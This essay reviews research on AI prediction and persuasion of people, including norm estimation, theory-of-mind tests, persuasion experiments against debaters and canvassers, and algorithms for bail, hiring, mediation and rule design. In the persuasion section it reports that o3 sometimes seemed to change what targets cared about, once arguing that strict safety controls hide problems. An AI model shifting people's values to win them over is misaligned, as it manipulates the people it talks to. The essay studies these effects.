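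These results are a strong warning to any institution that wants to plan individual lives, but they don't prove that the outcomes are unpredictable. The teams worked before modern language models, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact. Some of the error was probably irreducible, and some came from things nobody had recorded. The challenge also didn't include the families' own forecasts. A mother who knew that her landlord meant to sell the house might have predicted an eviction that no model could, or she might have been too hopeful, like the students in the daffodil study.

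### When people hear the prediction

People can also change their behaviour because of a prediction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it.

Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, because they think their vote matters less. If a newspaper publishes a turnout forecast of p, actual turnout will be:

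turnout = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 80%, turnout is 40%, while a forecast of 40% produces a turnout of 60%. To be correct, the published forecast p has to equal the turnout it produces, so p = 0.8 − 0.5p. The solution is p = 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 53.3%.

A value like this is called a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one exists whenever the forecast and the outcome lie in the same limited range and small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, the response is an unbroken line from the left side to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

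The argument fails for a single person who always does the opposite of any prediction he hears. If a machine tells him that he will vote, he stays at home, and if it tells him that he will stay at home, he votes. No machine, however capable, can tell him a correct prediction, but it can still know him well enough to be right every time if it seals its prediction in an envelope. It could even tell him something else first, since it would know how he would react.

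A crowd of such people can be easier to predict publicly than one of them. Suppose each person votes only if the published turnout forecast is below a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the forecast is p, turnout will be 1 − p, so a forecast of 50% will be correct. Total turnout changes smoothly with the forecast, even though each person switches abruptly between voting and not voting.

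A forecaster who doesn't know in advance how people will react could still find the fixed point in the first election example by trial and error, publishing each election's turnout as the forecast for the next. If her first forecast were 80%, turnout would be 40%, then 60%, 50% and 55%, with the error halving each time. This method fails with the contrary voters, because a forecast of 30% produces a result of 70% and vice versa, so the forecasts would alternate between the two indefinitely.

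Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such situations in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. A model is "performatively stable" if it is still the best one for the data that people produce in response to it. The 53.3% forecast is stable in this sense. They proved that, under some technical conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable one if people's behaviour changes weakly enough in response to the model. So a machine can sometimes learn to allow for people's reactions without understanding why they react.

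There may also be more than one stable prediction. If a trusted forecaster says that a sound bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail, but if she says it is safe, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so she can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

An accurate record may therefore give a false impression of how well a machine models people. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking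 only the second.

In the two main experiments, over 40% of participants who heard about an AI prediction gave up the certain dollar. When a random device filled the box instead, 26% did so in one experiment and about 15% in the other. The AI system didn't predict anything, and nobody had told participants it was accurate. In imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, so people may be reacting more to the authority of a predictor than to AI itself.

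In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted they would take both boxes, and for the rest it always predicted they would take one. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The increase came from the people it predicted would take both boxes. They kept finding the second box empty, and more of them started taking the certain dollar as well.

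Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But much of it may have happened simply because people had good reason to take the dollar after seeing several empty boxes. Institutions can still produce the same pattern. If an employment office predicts that a man won't find work and therefore refuses him a training course, he may stay unemployed because he wasn't trained. The system's prediction would then seem more accurate than his own view of his prospects.

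The employment office could test the predictions by giving some places on the course at random and seeing whether people predicted to stay unemployed found work. Preventing the predictions from affecting people in other ways would be harder. A security service can usually keep its forecasts secret, but an employment office often has to tell applicants why it refused them a course, and they may then stop applying for jobs or apply for many more.

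## What AI's results on social tests and in persuasion rest on

AI systems now beat most people on tests of emotional intelligence, estimate social norms more accurately than individuals do, and change more minds in text conversations than debating champions do. If they succeed because they understand people, these results support the view that social skill follows from general intelligence. Otherwise, the results are evidence that AI can succeed without social understanding, at least on tasks like those in the tests.

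### Estimating what people find acceptable

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's ratings were as close to the average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

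However, the models estimated the average, while the participants gave their own opinions. A man who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema might rate it 8, even if he could have guessed the average of 4.6. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people judging what is appropriate mostly report a shared standard. That is probably true of fighting in church, but less so of kissing at the cinema. A fairer test would ask the participants to estimate the average too.

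The participants also competed only as individuals. Judging by the standard errors in the study, the ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If people's differences from the average are random, the average rating of a panel of n people will be off by roughly:

0.8 × 2 ÷ √n

The 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average error. For six people, the result is about 0.65, so a model that beat every individual participant was about as accurate as a panel of six.

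Combining several models would help less than combining several people, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did. They also underrated mumbling there, perhaps because they did not account for it being the politest way to talk during a film. Three badly underrated reading in church, possibly because they took "reading" to mean reading a novel rather than a hymn book.

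In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between individuals and groups. They asked 25 language models and 73 social scientists to predict which features of academic papers go with discussion of racial or gender inequality. Individually, the models matched or beat the scientists on most tasks. But when they combined the predictions within each group, the scientists did significantly better on one task, scoring 0.58 to the models' 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither group had a clear lead on the other tasks where they compared combined predictions. The scientists' predictions varied more, so their errors cancelled out more. An institution that replaced a varied committee with copies of one model could lose this benefit even if the model was better than each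 member.

The models' knowledge of norms is also much weaker outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half their real size. The models also did poorly at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33.

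The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about what they find vulgar. If so, the models know the norms that people discuss but miss many that people follow without discussing, which is close to what Collins would expect of a machine that learns from text. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. None of the models detected the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. Court interpreters and immigration officers need this sort of knowledge.

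### Tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. In a typical question, someone starts a new job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker has to choose the most effective of four responses, which include leaving the job and making an effort to talk to people.

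The human average came from the studies that first validated the tests, and in several of those studies most participants were students. One test was validated on 112 Australian undergraduates, who may not be the best judges of how to handle problems at work. Another test asks people what they would most likely do when a colleague is upset, so an impatient person who answers honestly loses marks even if he knows what a kinder person would do.

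Experts set the correct answers for one of the tests, and those for the others came largely from psychological theories of emotion and conflict. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers agree with what psychologists think. Language models have probably been trained on a great deal of psychology, and the questions for at least three of the tests are online, so some of those questions may have been in the training data too.

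ChatGPT-4 probably didn't score well only by remembering the questions, because it could also write new tests. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as hard as the originals, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). This suggests that the model had learned something general about how people describe emotions and cope with them. It could still be bad at using that knowledge outside a test. A manager whose colleague bursts into tears has to notice what is wrong and think of something to say, without a list of answers to choose from.

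### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with short stories. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed tin of biscuits that have gone mouldy. A tester could ask whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the tin or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. *SimpleToM* (2024) is a collection of stories with these three kinds of questions. The stories never include what a character notices, so a model has to infer that people can't see through a tin.

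*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used these stories to test three fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right about what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below 50% suggests that the model usually predicted the shopper would act on information that, according to its own previous answer, she didn't have.

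Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. So the model could at least sometimes use what it knew when the prompt drew attention to it. Developers could build such reminders into their software by having the model write out what a person believes before it decides how to treat them. But 63.2% is not much better than guessing, and some fixes had side effects. When Saxena and colleagues showed the model an answered question about a similar story, its predictions of behaviour improved, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

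The gap was much smaller on another test, and on a third, one model did better at applying its knowledge than at stating it. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the frontier models in the norm and persuasion studies may not have the same weakness. The results do show that a model that scores well at recognising beliefs won't necessarily act on them.

Passing a theory-of-mind test does not show that a model can act well with other people. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls existing tests "broken" for language models, distinguishes the "literal" theory of mind they measure from the "functional" kind that matters when dealing with others. In simple games with very simple partners, models could be good at either one and poor at the other. For example, a model might correctly say that its partner always picks the right-hand option, then pick the left-hand one itself and lose the point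 for both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, likewise reports that models' actions do not consistently match their stated predictions about others.

These findings count against treating test scores as proof of social understanding. But AI could still succeed without the understanding these tests are meant to measure, as a model does when it plays well but predicts badly.

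### Persuading people without asking what they think

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to test whether a persuader needs to understand the person it is persuading. The persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Nine facts describe what the proposals would do, and the target knows only some of them. The target prefers C at first and would prefer B if it knew all nine. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others, and which facts these are depends on what the target knows and wants.

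A persuader who picked n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability:

(7/9)ⁿ × (1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ)

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The probability is highest for six picks, at about 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When persuaders could see the target's information and preferences, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When they had to find these out by asking, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. On average, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

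Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who had been told what to want. In the games where the persuader had to find out these people's views, o3 won 51%, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though the difference was not statistically significant. o3 still asked few questions, averaging less than one every two games. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

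The human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they were not simply making bad decisions. People also tended to say what they wanted without being asked, so o3 didn't have to find this out, which it was bad at. In a third experiment, where targets had their own opinions, o3 sometimes seemed to change what they cared about. In one conversation, for example, it argued that strict safety controls often hide problems.

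In that experiment, o3 won 94% of games when it could see the target's views and 43% when it couldn't, while people won 54% and 37%. But o3 played only 41 of those games, and Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in the last two experiments, mostly because targets had not started with the choice that best fitted their preferences. The failure with the program may also have come from poor planning rather than a poor grasp of minds. Another explanation, based on Kees's argument, is that a model with little practice at influencing people would not have learned when a question is worth asking.

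If newer models have the same weakness, it will matter more in some institutions than in others. Most people who apply for a benefit want the office to know their circumstances, and they explain a missed appointment before anyone asks. A system like o3 might handle these applicants well but fail with a landlord who is hiding an illegal eviction.

Moore and colleagues' results fit Shoresh and colleagues' finding that influencing others matters more than predicting them. When Shoresh and colleagues stopped the players in their games from exchanging messages, the differences between strong and weak models shrank greatly.

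### AI against debaters and canvassers

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparing these changes in opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

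The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professionals. Some had finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

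| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters prepared for about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. The table probably understates how much the gap narrowed. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

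When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, even the best was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and began its reply in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about as much as the debaters and took about as long. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

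The AI seems to have won by making more claims. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the normal one. People who talked to the slower version rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. They rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower. If the normal version had won mainly by understanding people, we would expect the rating for understanding to fall more than the other two.

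This would mean the AI's advantage doesn't depend on reading people well. A debater who reads her opponent well can pick the argument most likely to move him, but an AI that can make 37 claims doesn't have to pick. One of the claims may happen to persuade him, or the number of them may make the case look strong.

But in the same test, the AI also matched experts without any advantage in speed or length. It did as well as some of the best debaters in the world after they had spent about 16 paid hours on research and preparation. It had therefore already reached the expert level of the five bars, and producing more text at a faster pace took it further. Institutions would also have little reason to slow an AI down, so their staff would compete with the faster version.

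Even the slower AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, yet it only tied with them in persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' total by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The AI's conversations were somewhat longer, but that doesn't fully account for the difference. The debaters may have got more out of each claim by choosing it better, as one would expect of people with good social understanding.

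It is also unclear whether the claims themselves changed people's minds. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a very strong association, but it rests on only 13 averages, which hide most of the differences between individual conversations. Nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Slowing the AI down changed the delay, length and content of its messages at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

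The researchers had also told the AI to persuade people by giving them information. They chose this strategy because it had worked best in an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025). An AI with those instructions will make a lot of claims, so its results don't show how well it could have persuaded people with sympathy or careful questions.

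Some evidence suggests that a more personal approach would not have helped much. The *Science* study found that personalising messages had only a small effect. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Social understanding may help little when strangers discuss public policy by text for 15 minutes, with no knowledge of each other to draw on.

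### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment used real money because people can change an opinion on a survey without giving anything up. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

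This AI also had instructions to use information, specifically concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But the researchers didn't test a slower version, so nobody knows whether its lead came from the amount of information it gave. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, which suggests that the number of claims may matter less here. People rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy. The largest difference was in how much it had helped them plan what to do. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

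The experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act. But it barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, because giving 21 pence of an unexpected bonus to a famous charity is a small sacrifice that many people are glad to make. A request for a monthly donation would have been a harder test.

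### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up. Of the people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

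For an institution that needs a decision on the day, such as a signature or a single donation, only the immediate effect matters. A clinic that wants patients to keep taking their tablets for a year would get something closer to the later effect, unless it continued talking to them. An AI could do that cheaply, but the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations add to the effect or start to annoy people.

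The results might also differ in conversations that aren't typed. Canvassers can't use their voices or faces in a typed conversation, and the experiments also stopped them from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and standing may matter more in a courtroom or a negotiation, though they also cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

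The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a doctor who messages a patient can draw on years of trust. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) list trust, reputation and the risk of ostracism among the pressures that shape human social reasoning and that AI does not naturally experience. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, they ask whether a machine could have the benefits of theory of mind without these pressures.

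None of these pressures was very strong in the persuasion experiments. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The persuaders also had no continuing relationship to protect, unlike a debt adviser, who may have to explain herself the next time she meets a client she misled.

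## Machines in the work of courts, employers and mediators

Institutions spend much of their time assessing people, settling disagreements and making rules. Researchers have tried machines on four tasks of this kind: deciding which defendants should wait for trial in jail, interviewing job applicants, drafting statements that a divided group can support, and designing a rule for sharing money.

### Formulas and experts

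Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgement long before machine learning became common. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who weighs the facts about a person in his head predicts better than a clerk who puts the same facts into a fixed equation. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a later summary covered 136 studies that made such comparisons, and the experts' informal judgement was more accurate in at most 5% of them.

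Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgment in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially better in between 33% and 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in many of the others they only matched human judgment. Even matching it is striking, because applying a formula requires no insight into the person being assessed. The usual explanation is that people are good at collecting information about a person and worse at combining it into a decision.

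### Bail

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could make this choice better than New York City's judges. Under New York law, judges at bail hearings must consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court, not guilt or punishment.

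The algorithm used only the defendant's age, the current charge and the criminal record, including earlier failures to appear. The judges had this information too, but they also saw the defendant in person and received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which covers, for example, whether the defendant has a phone and expects anyone to come to court in support. The comparison was therefore between an algorithm and experts with a little institutional help.

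In the 2017 working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted an average 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

A full comparison is harder because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, nobody can say what the man would have done. The judge may have had a good reason that isn't in the records, such as a remark the defendant made at the hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and point out that most older comparisons of experts with formulas ignored it. Employers have the same problem, since they usually know only how the people they hired turned out.

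Court records lack this outcome only for defendants whom the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show whether jail would have prevented a failure to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues used this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Different judges in New York see similar defendants because case assignments depend largely on who is working that day.

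Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and select the ten it considers riskiest for jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

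Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, they calculated that the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. They describe these as reductions in crime, but in their New York data "crime" means failing to appear. The assumption could be wrong, though the results stayed similar when they assumed that judges had a good deal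 of useful private information.

Another algorithm was trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. A rule that released the defendants whom judges would usually release did far better than the judges did. The rule had no information about a defendant's manner or clothes. It followed the judges' general policy but left out the exceptions they made in particular cases, and on average those exceptions made the decisions worse. Meeting the defendant seems to have misled the judges more often than it informed them, even though this is where social understanding ought to help a judge.

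Little of this required advanced technology. Logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, also outperformed the judges, and machine learning increased that gain by about a quarter.

However, the exercise was a simulation, and the results have been much weaker when real judges have received risk scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but made errors at the same rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that both the tool and a language model would have done worse than the judge if either had decided alone.

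The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the number of people in jail constant and ask only who should be there. The Wisconsin tool's results also depended on how strict its designers had made it. In the cases where the judge didn't see its recommendation, the tool favoured cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. Many of the tool's errors came from recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. A tool can rank defendants well and still make such errors if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low. The Wisconsin tool also used a much simpler formula than the New York algorithm.

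In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research since then and find mixed results when machines compete with judges. They think risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason may be that courts mostly use old formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning to predict crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Six common pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

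A predictive tool would suit bail decisions better than most of a criminal court's other work. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the decision depends on one prediction. A sentencing judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, and a better forecast of reoffending doesn't determine how much each should count.

### Job interviews

In the bail research, people collected the information and the machine combined it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which a machine collects the information and people combine it. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a telephone interview with an AI, or a choice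 between the two.

The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
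|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 100 more offers than human interviews did, and 80 more people who were still in the job after a month. Of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 60.1% were still employed a month later, compared with 56.5% after a human interview. This suggests that the recruiters had not simply become less careful, since the extra employees should then have been more likely to leave. Almost half of the firm's recruiters who answered a survey expected the AI to lower retention, and only 13% expected an increase.

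The AI was more thorough than the recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of theirs. Applicants rated its interviews as less natural, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from being more pleasant to talk to. In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the advantage to consistency. When recruiters interview in different ways, some of the differences between applicants' results come from the interviewers. New York's judges had a similar problem, and in both cases a machine could improve matters by treating people more uniformly, without understanding any one of them especially well.

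The revision also reports that the new employees were no less productive than those whom human recruiters interviewed. But a month is a short time, and the results come from one firm and one kind of job. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist, though he and Henkel say the firm had no part in the analysis. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he says voice AI is probably best suited for now to structured jobs with many applicants.

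A job applicant also wants to help the interviewer and has good reason to answer questions about her work experience fully. Jabarian and Henkel mention research on debt-collection calls, where AI was less effective than human callers. A debtor may only want the call to end. The o3 model similarly did badly in the persuasion game when its target volunteered nothing.

If Meehl's successors are right that people are weak at combining information, the firm automated the wrong part of hiring. The AI conducted interviews, but recruiters still combined the interview and the test scores without a formula. When the AI had conducted the interview, they also gave it less weight and the language test more. A formula might have made better use of the AI's fuller interviews, but the experiment didn't include one.

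### Mediation

A mediator has to find out what people think and then produce something they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a language-model system built to do part of this work, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised the draft, and the system revised it.

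Tessler and colleagues trained the system on several rounds of data from people to produce statements that groups would approve of. It therefore had a model of people, though a narrow one. It could estimate what someone with certain opinions would endorse, but its only information about the group's members was what they wrote.

In a study of 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the AI's mediation. Simply sharing opinions with one another did not have this effect, so the change didn't come merely from learning what others thought. Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements gave dissenting opinions a prominent place, although a system that aims at approval might be expected to side with the majority.

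The human mediators in this comparison only had to write a statement, which is a small part of what mediators do. In a dispute between neighbours, a mediator may also meet each side alone, work out what they would privately accept, and keep someone angry from walking out. The neighbours also have something to lose. They may agree that hedges should be a reasonable height and still disagree about who will cut the one between them. The group statements in the experiment didn't commit anyone to anything.

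*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the results are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. This objection has some force if people keep agreements partly because they worked them out together. A group might prefer the machine's wording but feel less bound by it. Testing that would require following groups after they had agreed to make a sacrifice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such systems work, despite much speculation.

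### Designing a rule

Legislatures and ministries also write rules for how other people deal with one another. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had a machine design a rule for sharing profits in a simple investment game. Players start with unequal amounts of money and decide how much to put into a common fund, and the rule determines how they share the fund's profit.

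The AI practised on simulated players modelled on real ones, and learned to find a rule that people would vote for. Its rule took into account how much players contributed relative to what they had. If one player has £10 and invests £5, while another has £2 and invests all of it, sharing the profit in proportion to the amounts invested would give the first player 71% and the second 29%. Sharing it in proportion to the fraction of their money each invested would give the first 33% and the second 67%.

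The AI's rule was of this second, relative kind, according to the University of Exeter (2022), whose economist Oliver Hauser worked on the study. The rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little. Koster and colleagues found that a majority of real people who played under both this rule and one designed by humans voted for the AI's. The AI was given no definition of fairness and needed only information about how people in this game invest and vote.

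But the game recorded exactly how much each player had, whereas a tax authority has to discover this from people who may be hiding it. Koster and colleagues themselves present the work as a proof of concept. Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, are harsher and call it essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning.

Maximising votes is also risky. In a group of four, a rule that took everything from one player and divided it among the others could win by three votes to one. The AI's rule did not do this, but the goal of winning votes would have allowed it. Constitutions protect minorities because majorities sometimes want such rules. The researchers also chose the game, the goal and the alternative on the ballot before the AI began, whereas legislators spend much of their time fighting over those choices.

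### Whether people accept a machine's decision

No machine made the final decision about a real defendant, applicant or citizen in these studies, so the evidence on acceptance is mostly about machines that do part of the work while a person decides.

Applicants readily accepted that arrangement. When the recruitment firm let them choose, 78% of those who made a choice took the AI interviewer. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation. Among applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI, about 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Those who received offers accepted them 92.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% after human interviews, a difference that Jabarian and Henkel could not distinguish from chance. About one in seven applicants completed a survey, and they rated the two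 kinds of interview as equally fair. In the survey, 3.3% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one.

Other employers may find applicants less willing to do AI interviews. *Better Together* (2025) describes hiring experiments in which only about a quarter of the people invited to an AI interview completed it. These interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, and nobody offered the same applicants a human interview of that length, so the AI may not have been the reason so few completed them.

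Choosing the machine can also hurt an applicant. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off once employers do this. An applicant who understood that might pick the human interviewer even if they had no objection to the machine.

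People would probably find it harder to accept rejection by a machine than an interview with one. The firm's applicants knew that a person would make the decision, so their reactions don't show how they would have taken a rejection by the AI. They might have wanted to be able to appeal to a person, even if appeals seldom changed the result. A defendant sent to jail has more at stake and would presumably want this more.

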